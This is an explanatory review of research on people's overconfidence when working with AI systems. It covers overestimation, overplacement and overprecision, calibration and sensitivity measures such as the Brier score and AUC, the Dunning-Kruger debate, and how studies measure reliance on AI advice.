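# Overconfidence and failures of realism in people's interactions with AI systems

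## What overconfidence means when a person works with an AI

Overconfidence is confidence that is higher than the results justify. Psychologists usually measure it by giving people a test, asking how sure they are of their answers or how well they think they did, and comparing that with their actual scores. Researchers can make the same comparison when people answer with the help of an AI system, such as a chatbot, but people then have to judge the system's ability and the quality of what they produce together, as well as their own ability.

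In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. It answered that she drives an older Fiat 500, from 2007, and that the car reflects her practical nature. The car in the film is a Toyota Aygo. Someone who has never seen the film has no obvious way to catch the error, and the year makes the answer sound as if someone had looked it up.

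The experimenters used six questions of this kind, and participants could always suspend judgement, meaning that they could decline to answer or write "I don't know". In the experiment that measured confidence, people without the AI rated their confidence at 29.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and got 28% of the questions right. People who could ask the AI did so on more than five of the six questions. Their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10% right. (These figures are for participants who earned nothing extra for accuracy.)

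Part of the first group's low confidence presumably comes from people who declined to answer and then rated themselves near zero, but this can't explain much of it. The group declined only 17% of the questions, and even if all of those were rated zero, the other ratings would average about 36.

The researchers deliberately picked details that the model nearly always got wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often chatbots err in ordinary use. But it very clearly separates feeling sure from being right.

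### Oneself, the AI and the joint result

The participant who wrote "Fiat 500" may have been right that they knew nothing about Monica's car. They misjudged the AI, and that mistake carried over into their answer. Someone else could judge the AI's quality fairly accurately but overestimate their own. The description "the user was overconfident" is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the user was overconfident about.

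Researchers ask about these judgements separately. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had people make a prediction and rate their confidence in it, then showed them the AI's prediction and confidence and asked for a second rating. They treated the first rating as confidence in oneself and the second as confidence in the joint decision. Neither rating measures confidence in the AI, which requires a separate question.

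Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, collected all three judgements from the same people. Their 246 participants worked on 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with ChatGPT-4o open beside the questions, and had to send it at least one message per problem.

| What participants judged | Average guess, out of 20 | Average measured score |
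|---|---|---|
| Themselves without AI | 11.61 | These people took no test without AI |
| The AI alone | 17.74 | 13.65 |
| Themselves with the AI | 16.50 | 12.98 |

Participants overestimated the AI's score by about four points and their joint score with it by three and a half. Their guess in the first row, for working without AI, cannot be checked exactly. But an earlier group of 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI scored roughly three points below the AI users, which suggests that the guess of 11.61 was only a bit high and that participants made larger errors when estimating scores that involved the AI.

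Participants misjudged the level of performance, but they correctly guessed that the AI alone would do better than the pair. The difference was small.

Confidence in oneself can mean confidence in one's work or in one's own ability. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of this literature, Koch (2026) points out that two people can hand in identical work with very different levels of understanding. Before AI help, a novice's essay mostly read like one, so its quality was decent evidence of the writer's ability. A novice who uses a chatbot loses that evidence, and can be right that the essay is good but wrong to think they could defend it or write the next one alone.

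### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) noticed that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors, and that mixing them up had caused much of the apparent contradiction in the field. Their names for the three errors are now standard.

Overestimation means thinking one did better than one did. For example, the LSAT participants guessed they had about 17 correct answers when they had 13. Roughly 64% of the empirical studies Moore and Healy found were about overestimation.

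Overplacement means ranking oneself too high compared with other people. Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants what share of the others they had outperformed, and the average answer was about 69%. Any one participant may well have outperformed that many, but the true average for the group has to be about 50%.

Overprecision means being too sure that a belief or estimate is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, and give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the answer less than half the time. Suppose a planner asks a chatbot how much water a town uses in a day, is given a single figure, 12 million litres, and says she is 90% sure the true figure is between 11 and 13 million. If she does this for twenty towns and the true figure is outside her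 range for ten of them, she is overprecise. This can be so even if her figures are too high as often as too low and she doesn't think she is better than other planners.

The three forms of overconfidence can occur separately, but some methods don't distinguish them. When a researcher asks "how sure are you that this answer is right?", being too sure counts as both overestimation and overprecision. The 75.9 in the film experiment is this kind of measure. Moore and Healy therefore prefer to ask people how many questions they got right over a whole set.

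### Calibration and sensitivity

Even with a single kind of confidence rating there are two separate things to get right.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct, and the same match holds at other confidence levels. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are on average.

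Suppose two people each answer ten questions with a chatbot's help and each get six right. Anna gives 95% confidence to her six correct answers and 75% to her four wrong ones. Her average confidence is 87%, far above her 60% success rate, so she is overconfident. But if she has time to check only four answers, she will check the four wrong ones, because she is less confident in them. Ben gives 60% to every answer, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his ratings don't help him decide which answers to check.

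AI systems can have Ben's problem too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared an AI's confidence in its correct and incorrect predictions and found that the two overlapped heavily on some datasets. Even if such an AI does well on average, its confidence can be of little use in deciding which predictions to doubt.

The LSAT participants did not have much of either quality. Their confidence averaged about 82 out of 100 on correct answers and 77 on wrong ones, while they got roughly 65% of the problems right. For 210 of the 246 participants, confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better than chance. So most people had some sense of which answers were wrong, but a five-point gap is small to act on, and few people would feel the need to recheck an answer when their confidence was 77.

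Overconfidence is related to two broader concepts, metacognition and realism. Metacognition is monitoring and judging one's own thinking and performance, including deciding whether one knows enough to answer. In the first of the film experiments, people without AI suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI did so on only 6%, although they had learned nothing true about the films. Realism is agreement between what a person believes about their own or an AI's reliability and the measured reliability. A realistic user can have a low or high opinion of an AI, depending on how good it is at the task.

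### Hard tasks and weak performers

Two well-known patterns appear in nearly all confidence data, with or without AI, and are easy to mistake for an effect of AI.

The hard-easy effect is people's tendency to overestimate how well they do on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Placement, or how people rank themselves against others, shows the opposite pattern. People tend to think they are worse than others on hard tasks and better on easy ones. Moore and Healy cite an experiment in which the average student gave themselves a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, apparently without considering that the other student knew nothing about the plants either.

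Moore and Healy explain both halves of this pattern with one idea. After a test, people have only a rough sense of their own score, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand. They know even less about other people's scores, so they rely on that expectation more. Suppose a student expects 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is hard and everyone, including her, gets 2. She senses that it went badly and guesses 3 for herself and 4 for the others. She has overestimated her score and underplaced herself, but not out of vanity. On an easy quiz where everyone gets 8, the same reasoning leads her to guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, so she underestimates her score and overplaces herself.

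The film result is probably not just the hard-easy effect, because the people without AI faced the same hard questions and their average confidence was close to their success rate. In the LSAT study, participants both overestimated their scores and overplaced themselves, which is unexpected under the simplest form of Moore and Healy's account. That account assumes that a person's rough feeling about how the test went is right on average. A chatbot that answers every problem fluently could plausibly inflate that feeling, so that a fairly hard test feels easy.

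The other pattern is the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which low performers overestimate their results more than high performers do. In the original 1999 studies by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, students who scored at the 12th percentile on average placed themselves at the 62nd. Weak performers still rate themselves below strong performers, but not nearly far enough below. Popular versions often wrongly describe the least able people as the most confident. Kruger and Dunning explained the effect by arguing that recognising a good answer takes the same skill as producing one. Other researchers think much of the pattern is a statistical by-product of noisy self-ratings.

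Koch argues that it is too crude to say, as people often do, that chatbots make the Dunning-Kruger effect worse. On Koch's account, the effect presumes that people judge themselves by work that reflects their skill, and AI help weakens the link between work and skill for everybody. Using a statistical model, Fernandes and colleagues found no Dunning-Kruger effect among people who used ChatGPT, although these people overestimated themselves more than people without it had.

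### Before and after the advice

How confident a person feels beforehand affects whether they ask the AI and whether they accept its advice. The advice then changes how confident they feel, and they carry that confidence into the next decision.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, split the middle of this process into steps they could observe. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation of it, and could revise after each.

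- Alone, they got 37.0% right, with confidence at 3.66.
- After the AI's answer, they got 49.8% right, with confidence at 3.61.
- After the explanation, they got 48.8% right, with confidence at 3.81.

The AI's answer made people more accurate without making them more confident, while the explanation raised only their confidence. Someone who judged the explanations by how sure people felt afterwards would have wrongly considered them a success.

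Each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale was also associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagreed. This result is exploratory and comes from a small group, but the direction is what one would expect.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) compared people randomly assigned to receive AI advice with people who received none. The people who received advice gained more confidence in themselves from before the task to after it. Those who relied on the advice more also gained more confidence, both in themselves and in the AI. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed and stayed there after the AI was gone.

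More trust in the AI should make a person more likely to accept its next answer, but more trust in themselves should make them more likely to reject it, so the net effect on their next choice isn't obvious. Accepting wrong advice from an AI is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Too much confidence in oneself leads to under-reliance. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject recommendations they should have accepted.

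The puzzle-solvers probably lost a good deal of accuracy this way. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet they were right 37% of the time alone and only about 50% of the time after seeing its answer. Unlike people in the film experiments, who readily took bad advice, they left good advice unused. It may matter that the puzzle-solvers had already committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it before they saw the AI's, whereas many of the people asked about Monica's car had no answer of their own to defend.

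## How to score confidence against results

To score a person's confidence, researchers usually ask for a confidence rating after each answer and, at the end, an estimate of how many answers were right. They then mark the answers against a key. They have to withhold feedback until then, because people who learn how they are doing will adjust their later ratings.

Suppose Clara answers ten questions with a chatbot's help. She is 90% confident in five of her answers, and four of those are right. She is 70% confident in the other five, and two of those are right. At the end she guesses that she got eight right, but she actually got six.

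### Scoring ten answers

Clara's overestimation is her guess minus her score, 8 − 6 = +2. This number is easy to collect and understand, but it doesn't show which answers she trusted. Someone who guesses six and gets six has an overestimation of zero, even if they are wrong about which six they got right.

Mean bias is average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Clara's average confidence is 80% and she got 60% right, so her bias is +20 percentage points. Because bias is an average, it doesn't show how errors vary across answers. Clara was 10 points too confident in the answers she rated at 90% and 30 points too confident in those she rated at 70%, so most of her overconfidence was in the answers she was less sure of. Someone whose confidence is 20 points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half has a bias of zero.

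Errors can't cancel like this in the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each answer, write the confidence as a fraction, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. Clara's ten answers give:

- four right answers at 0.9, at 0.01 each: 0.04
- one wrong answer at 0.9: 0.81
- two right answers at 0.7, at 0.09 each: 0.18
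- three wrong answers at 0.7, at 0.49 each: 1.47

The sum is 2.50, and the average over ten answers is 0.25. Lower is better, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 0. Clara's score is poor, because she would have got the same 0.25 by writing 50% next to every answer.

To see where the 0.25 comes from, statisticians split it into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty.

- **Calibration error** is the squared gap between confidence and success at each confidence level, averaged over the answers. Clara's gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Their squares are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05.
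- **Resolution** is how far her success at each confidence level departs from her overall success rate of 0.6. She got 0.8 right at the higher level and 0.4 at the lower one. Both differ from 0.6 by 0.2, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. This part is to her credit, so it comes off the score.
- **Uncertainty** is the share she got right times the share she got wrong, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It has nothing to do with her ratings.

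Put together, 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.25.

Uncertainty makes up nearly all of Clara's score, which is a good reason not to compare raw Brier scores between people who had an AI and people who didn't. If a better chatbot raised her success rate from 60% to 90%, uncertainty would fall from 0.24 to 0.09, and her Brier score could improve a great deal even if her judgement didn't.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures only sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Clara has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 possible pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 12 pairs (four correct at 90%, three wrong at 70%) and the lower rating in 2. The other 10 pairs are ties, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is therefore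 (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. It would be 0.5 if the ratings didn't separate right from wrong answers at all, and 1 if they separated them perfectly.

The "curve" comes from another way of getting the same number. If Clara trusted only answers with 90% confidence, she would trust four of her six correct answers and one of her four wrong ones. The curve plots the share of correct answers she would trust against the share of wrong ones at every cut-off, and the area under it is 17/24.

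Anna and Ben, the two chatbot users from the discussion of calibration and sensitivity, also got six out of ten answers right. Anna gave 95% confidence to her correct answers and 75% to her wrong ones, and Ben gave 60% to every answer.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | +27 points | 0 | +20 points |
| Brier score | 0.227 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Calibration error | 0.227 | 0 | 0.050 |
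| Resolution | 0.240 | 0 | 0.040 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Anna and Ben have almost the same Brier score, but a researcher who reported only bias would rank Ben higher, and one who reported only AUC would rank Anna higher.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair. Li and Steyvers make this point about AI systems, whose confidence scores engineers can often adjust after training. The arithmetic is the same for people. If someone who knew Clara's record read her 90% as 80% and her 70% as 40%, her calibration error would vanish and her Brier score would drop to 0.20. Her AUC would stay at 0.71, because relabelling the ratings doesn't change their order.

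Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to judge a person. Even a perfectly calibrated person who used the same two confidence levels would get an average calibration error of 0.03 over ten answers by chance, and Clara's 0.05 isn't much worse.

### Separating sensitivity from skill

The AUC tends to rise when people get better at the task, even if they are no better at judging themselves. *The future of metacognition research* gives this as the main remaining weakness of the measure, which is unaffected by a habit of giving high or low ratings. Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy are worse because such habits can distort them too, as Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition*.

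Imagine two people who repeatedly judge which of two faint patterns is on a screen. Both base their confidence on the same evidence they used to answer, so neither could judge their own answers any better. One gets 69% right and the other 84%. Under signal detection theory, the standard theory of such tasks, the weaker one will have an AUC of about 0.66 and the stronger one about 0.80. The stronger person's AUC is higher because they see more clear cases, in which they are confident and nearly always right.

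Signal detection theory measures skill as d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the two patterns in the person's perception relative to the random variation in what they perceive. The two people above have a d′ of 1 and 2. Meta-d′ is calculated from confidence ratings. It is the d′ that would produce the person's observed pattern of confidence if they lost no information between answering and rating. If someone has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, their confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as that of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1.4. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* uses the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, here 0.7, to measure metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence drew on all the information their answers did.

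This solution suits laboratory tasks but fits chatbot use badly. In its standard form, it needs many questions with two possible answers each, and it assumes that a person's answer and confidence come from the same evidence. When Clara copies an answer from a chatbot, the answer comes from the chatbot's evidence, and she may have almost none of her own. The assumptions can fail even without AI. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, could not use this kind of model on an ordinary knowledge test.

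Studies of chatbot users mostly report the AUC, or the plain difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Comparing groups on these measures can mislead if their scores differ. In a follow-up to the LSAT study, Fernandes and colleagues found nearly the same AUC with ChatGPT (0.62) as without it (0.61), but the ChatGPT users also got many more problems right, so the similar AUCs don't show equal insight. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* compares 17 measures, none of them perfect.

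### Counting misses to measure overprecision

Clara's numbers don't isolate overprecision, because her ratings mix it with overestimation. To measure overprecision separately, the researcher needs ranges like the water planner's. Suppose Clara gives 90% ranges for ten quantities with the chatbot's help. If she is right about her own precision, about nine will contain the true value. If only six do, she is probably overprecise, since someone with accurate 90% ranges would get six or fewer only about 1% of the time. Seven would be weaker evidence, since that person would get seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

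These percentages assume that the ten errors are independent, which is doubtful when one chatbot supplies all the estimates. If it uses the same wrong figure for water use per person in ten towns, Clara can miss ten times because of one mistake. A researcher should vary the subjects of the questions, or count estimates that share an assumption as one.

Counting misses also ignores the width of the ranges. Clara could get exactly nine out of ten by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. A stricter score, where lower is better, adds the width of each range to 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it. If Clara gives 11 to 13 million litres and the truth is 14 million, she scores 2 for the width and 20 for the miss, a total of 22. A range of 8 to 16 million would have scored only 8. The multiplier is 20 because that gives an honest 90% range, with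 a 5% chance of a miss on each side, the lowest average score.

### Getting people to give honest ratings

Moore and Healy preferred to ask people for one estimate of their total score, because confidence in single answers mixes two kinds of overconfidence. McIntosh and colleagues prefer ratings for each answer, because they think people often estimate a total by falling back on a default guess. They describe a study by Claessens and colleagues in which 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19 and rated their own knowledge out of 10. The average rating was close to 7 whether people had done well or badly. But they also rated how certain they were of each answer, and the worst performers were considerably less certain than the best, so they had some idea of what they didn't know even though their overall ratings didn't show it.

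Researchers can easily ask people for both their confidence on each problem and a guess at their total score, and the two can differ. In the follow-up study, the people without AI had an average confidence of about 75 out of 100 on single problems, which would imply 15 correct answers out of 20. They guessed that they had got 13.6 right, and they actually got 9.7. They overestimated themselves by about five problems on the first measure and about four on the second.

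Part of the difference may come from the scale. Participants set a slider that ran from "unsure" to "certain", and someone who set it to 75 did not necessarily mean that three out of four such answers would be right. With five options per problem, a guess is right 20% of the time, but "unsure" was at 0. To calculate calibration, researchers should ask for a probability and explain what it means.

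A badly designed payment can give people a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose Clara thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The researcher promises her one cent for each point of confidence if she is right, and one cent for each point below 100% if she is wrong. If she reports 70%, she can expect 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents. If she reports 100%, she can expect 70 cents, so the payment rewards her for claiming to be certain.

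Paying people by the Brier score encourages them to report their confidence honestly. A person receives a dollar for each answer, minus a dollar times her squared error. If she believes her chance of being right is p and reports r, her expected loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is smallest when she reports exactly what she believes. With p at 0.7, she expects to lose 21 cents by reporting 70%, 25 cents by reporting 90% and 30 cents by reporting 100%. Economists call a payment incentive-compatible when honesty pays best, as it does here if people care only about their average winnings. Someone who dislikes risk may report closer to 50%, because at 50% she loses 25 cents whether she is right or wrong.

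Paying people to estimate their scores accurately seems to help less than one might hope. In their follow-up study, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus to people whose guessed total came close to their real one, but participants still overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. There is no sign that they exploited the bonus by answering carelessly and then correctly guessing a low score. ChatGPT users with the bonus scored 13.3 on average, compared with 13.0 for those in the original study, who had no bonus. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, paid no bonus, partly because incentives hadn't made people more accurate in earlier work.

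This suggests that most people aren't lying about their confidence, and that paying them for honesty can't give them knowledge they lack.

A harder problem is that asking about confidence may change what people do. Someone who has to rate an answer may reread it and notice a mistake they would have missed. Someone who rates their own answer before seeing the AI's has committed to it, and may then leave good advice unused, as the puzzle-solvers did. To measure these effects, a researcher can ask a random half of the participants for ratings, then compare how well the two halves do and how often they accept the AI's answers. Everyone can still estimate their total score at the end, when it can no longer affect their answers.

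### How noise can look like a Dunning-Kruger effect

Researchers usually show the Dunning-Kruger effect with a quartile plot. They sort people into four equal groups by test score and plot each group's average score next to its average self-estimate. The bottom group's estimate is typically far above its score, and the top group's is close to its score or a little below.

Luck alone can produce this picture. Suppose a thousand people each have a 60% chance of getting any question right, and all of them guess that they got seven out of ten. By chance, the bottom quarter will average about 4 correct answers and the top quarter about 8. On the plot, the "worst" people overestimate themselves by three and the "best" underestimate themselves by one, although everyone has the same skill and self-knowledge. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people chosen for an extreme value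 on one measure are usually less extreme on another, unless the two measures agree perfectly.

The same can happen when people differ in skill but have little idea how skilled they are. The hospital visitors in the bottom quarter got about 35% of the Covid quiz right, and those in the top quarter about 55%. Everybody rated themselves at about 7 out of 10, so the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by about 35 points and the top quarter by about 15. McIntosh and colleagues argue that calculating each person's overestimation and comparing it with their score doesn't avoid this problem. Overestimation is the self-rating minus the score, so it will almost always correlate negatively with the score.

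Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, therefore looked for patterns that regression to the mean would not produce. If less able people really have worse insight, their self-estimates should be more scattered than those of able people, and the line relating self-estimates to ability should bend. Gignac and Zajenkowski had 929 people from the general community rate their own intelligence and take the Advanced Raven's Progressive Matrices, a difficult reasoning test. They found no significant difference in scatter and an almost perfectly straight line. They concluded that the effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier reports suggested. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected that the result may depend on how they recoded the self-ratings.

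David Dunning's defence of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in The Psychologist, describes an experiment that addresses the problem of luck. Jan Feld and colleagues sorted students by their grades in previous courses rather than by the test whose score they were estimating, so bad luck on the test couldn't put a student in the bottom group. The effect got somewhat smaller but didn't go away. This method removes much of the artefact, but it can't show why weaker students overestimate more. They might be worse at noticing errors, or all students might be relying on much the same expectation.

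Jansen and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations. They first built a mathematical version of the idea that people combine what they expected beforehand with their impression of how each question went. The impression can be wrong, and the chance that a person is wrong about whether they solved a problem is the model's error rate. They then repeated two of Kruger and Dunning's studies with much larger samples, 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for logical reasoning. (The logical reasoning sample is the group without AI that Fernandes and colleagues later compared their ChatGPT users with.)

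In one version of the model, everyone has the same error rate. Weak performers still overestimate themselves, because their expectation pulls their estimate up towards the average. In the other version, people with lower scores have a higher error rate, as Kruger and Dunning had claimed. The two versions predict almost the same values for the four averages on a quartile plot and differ mainly for very high and very low scores, so Jansen and colleagues needed thousands of people and compared both versions with each person's estimate.

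The version with unequal error rates fitted slightly better in both studies, and the statistical evidence for it was strong. In the logical reasoning study, the best-fitting error rate fell from 50% (the same as tossing a coin) for someone with no correct answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. Allowing the rate to vary reduced the model's squared errors by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logical reasoning. So weak performers may well be worse at spotting their mistakes, but this explains little of the variation in how people rate themselves.

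Jansen and colleagues also used test scores as the best available stand-in for ability, so luck in those scores could still have affected the shape of the curve. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes an analysis by Chris Dawson and David de Meza that corrects for luck in large replication datasets. They found that more able people tend to be more overconfident, the opposite of the classic pattern.

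McIntosh and colleagues come closest to testing the popular version of the effect, which is that ignorant people are the most confident. Among 537 people in the UK, those who knew less about biology and probability were less confident in their answers, which is good evidence against that idea. It doesn't quite settle whether they are more overconfident, because the study uses "metacognitive bias" to mean average confidence, without subtracting accuracy. Someone who gets 40% right with 60% confidence is less confident than someone who gets 80% right with 85% confidence, but is overconfident by 20 points rather than 5.

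The dispute is still open, but it is fairly clear that in studies of AI users, a quartile plot is very weak evidence about who has insight into their own performance. If the plot is flatter or steeper after people use AI, the cause could be a change in the spread of scores.

### A model with skill, bias and noise

Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that treats luck explicitly. Each person has a skill θ that the researcher can't observe. The test score and the person's own estimate of it both depend on that skill:

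- actual score ~ Binomial(n, Φ(θ))
- estimated score ~ Binomial(n, Φ((θ + b)/σ))

Here n is the number of questions, and "~ Binomial(n, p)" means that the score behaves like the number of successes in n tries, each with a chance p of success, so it depends partly on luck. The function Φ turns any number into a chance between 0 and 1, so a θ of −1 means a 16% chance of getting a question right, 0 means 50% and 1 means 84%. The bias b and the noise σ apply to a whole group, such as everyone who used ChatGPT.

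If b is 0 and σ is 1, the two lines are identical and people's estimates are right on average. A b above 0 means that people judge themselves as if they were more skilled than they are. A σ above 1 means that their estimates respond too weakly to their real skill, because dividing by a larger number pulls everybody's estimate closer to the middle. With a b of 0.5, the model predicts the following:

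| Real chance of a correct answer | Self-estimate if σ = 1 | Self-estimate if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 50% | 69% | 60% |
| 84% | 93% | 77% |

With σ at 1, all three people overestimate themselves. With σ at 2, the weakest overestimates by 24 points and the strongest underestimates by 7, which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern. Fernandes and colleagues therefore require both b above 0 and σ above 1 to conclude that the effect is present. The model also treats a guess of 20 out of 20 as "20 or more", since even an extremely confident person can't guess any higher.

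Clara's results show why the model needs data from a group. Her six correct answers suggest a θ of about 0.25. Her guess of eight would fit a b of 0.59 if σ is 1, but it would fit a b of 1.43 just as well if σ is 2. Only data from people with different levels of skill can show which is right, and there is less evidence to separate the two if an AI brings everyone's scores close together.

"Noise" is a slightly misleading name for σ. A value above 1 shows that people in general don't adjust their estimates enough to their own skill. It doesn't show that weak performers have worse insight than strong ones, because σ is the same for everyone in the group. This is compatible with Jansen and colleagues' account in which everyone has the same error rate and relies on prior expectations.

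### Why a comparison group without AI matters

Clara overestimated her score by two with a chatbot's help, but she might have done the same without it. To attribute any of the gap to the AI, a researcher needs to know how much similar people misjudge their scores when they work alone. The LSAT studies show that this baseline varies a lot depending on who those people are.

Fernandes and colleagues had no group without AI in their original study, so they compared their ChatGPT users with an earlier sample of 3,543 people from Jansen and colleagues. The ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by 3.5 problems on average and the earlier sample by 1.4, which made it look as if ChatGPT had more than doubled the error. In the follow-up study, they recruited both groups themselves, and the ChatGPT users overestimated by 3.8 problems and the people without AI by 3.9. The bias b was about twice as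 high with ChatGPT in the first comparison but no higher in the second.

The two groups without AI had nearly the same average score, 9.5 in the earlier sample and 9.7 in the new one, but the new participants guessed they had scored 13.6, while the earlier ones guessed 10.9. The studies were years apart and used different recruitment websites, and only the new one had a bonus for accurate estimates. Only the new participants had also rated their confidence after every problem. After moving a slider to about 75 twenty times, they may have felt that they must have got most of the problems right. A reader could easily mistake the effect of any of these differences for an effect of AI.

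A good comparison group gets the same questions, payment and rating scales as the group with AI, and researchers assign people to the groups at random. Researchers also need to watch whom they exclude afterwards. Fernandes and colleagues started the follow-up with 250 people in each group and dropped 43 from the group without AI but only 5 from the ChatGPT group, mostly for finishing too fast. If the people who rushed would have rated themselves differently from the others, excluding them could have shifted the comparison.

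Even when the comparison group is perfect, the hard-easy effect can distort the comparison, because people usually overestimate themselves less on easier tests. The ChatGPT users got about 13 problems right and the others fewer than 10, so the same test was in effect easier with AI. Yet the ChatGPT users didn't overestimate themselves less than the others did, so ChatGPT may have made people somewhat more overconfident, and their higher scores may have hidden the increase.

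## Deciding whether to take the AI's advice

In each case, a person should follow the AI's advice if the AI is more likely to be right than they are. But the person can only estimate these probabilities, and overestimating either the AI or themselves can lead to the wrong choice.

Suppose Dina checks insurance claims for fraud. She is right about 60% of claims, and her AI system is right about 75%. If she believes that she is right 80% of the time, she will reject the AI's advice whenever they disagree. Because of this overconfidence, she will get 60% of the claims right instead of 75%. Overrating the AI can lower her accuracy just as much. If she is right 75% of the time and the AI 60%, but she believes the AI is right 80% of the time, she will accept its advice whenever they disagree and get only 60% right.

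The loss comes entirely from claims they disagree on. In the first case, out of 100 claims, the AI might be right and Dina wrong on 30, and the reverse on 15. Other splits are possible, but the first number is always 15 higher than the second.

Overconfidence hurts Dina's accuracy here only if it changes her choice. If she thought she was right 70% of the time, she would be overconfident by 10 points but would still follow the AI. At 76%, she would follow her own judgment instead and lose the full 15 points. If she overrated herself and the AI by the same amount, she would still make the right choice every time about whether to follow it.

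The rule also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If accusing an honest customer is three times as bad as missing a fraud, Dina should accuse someone only when fraud is more than 75% likely, whether the suspicion is hers or the AI's.

Dina can start from average success rates, but she may also be able to tell that the AI handles a particular claim badly. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no visible pattern. If all the AI's errors are random, Dina should always follow her own judgement or always follow the AI's, whichever is better on average. To do better than either would alone, she needs some idea of which claims the AI gets wrong.

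### Answering twice

If Dina's final answer matches the AI's, she may have followed its advice, or she may have already had the same answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, researchers often have people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again, as the puzzle-solvers did. Psychologists first used this method to study advice from other people.

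When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the water planner first estimates that a town uses 10 million litres a day. The chatbot's figure is 14 million, and she settles on 11 million. She moved a quarter of the way to the chatbot's figure, so her weight of advice is 0.25. Ignoring the chatbot would give 0 and copying it would give 1.

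The best weight to give the chatbot's estimate depends on how accurate the planner and the chatbot each are. Suppose that she is typically off by 2 million litres and the chatbot by 1 million, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. The weight that minimises her average squared error is then 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8, which would make her answer 13.2 million. Her typical error would be about 0.9 million litres with that weight, 1 million if she copied the chatbot, and 1.5 million with the weight of 0.25 she used. So even the less accurate estimate helps when the answer is a number, which isn't true of a yes-or-no question where one has to pick a side. A weight of 0.25 would be right only if her own typical error were about 0.6 million litres, less than a third of the 2 million assumed here.

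This measure means very little when the advice is close to the first answer. If the planner says 10 million, the chatbot says 10.1 million and she settles on 10.5 million, her weight of advice is 5. The measure also doesn't show whether she was right to change her answer.

For questions with right and wrong answers, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that do take this into account:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
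- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

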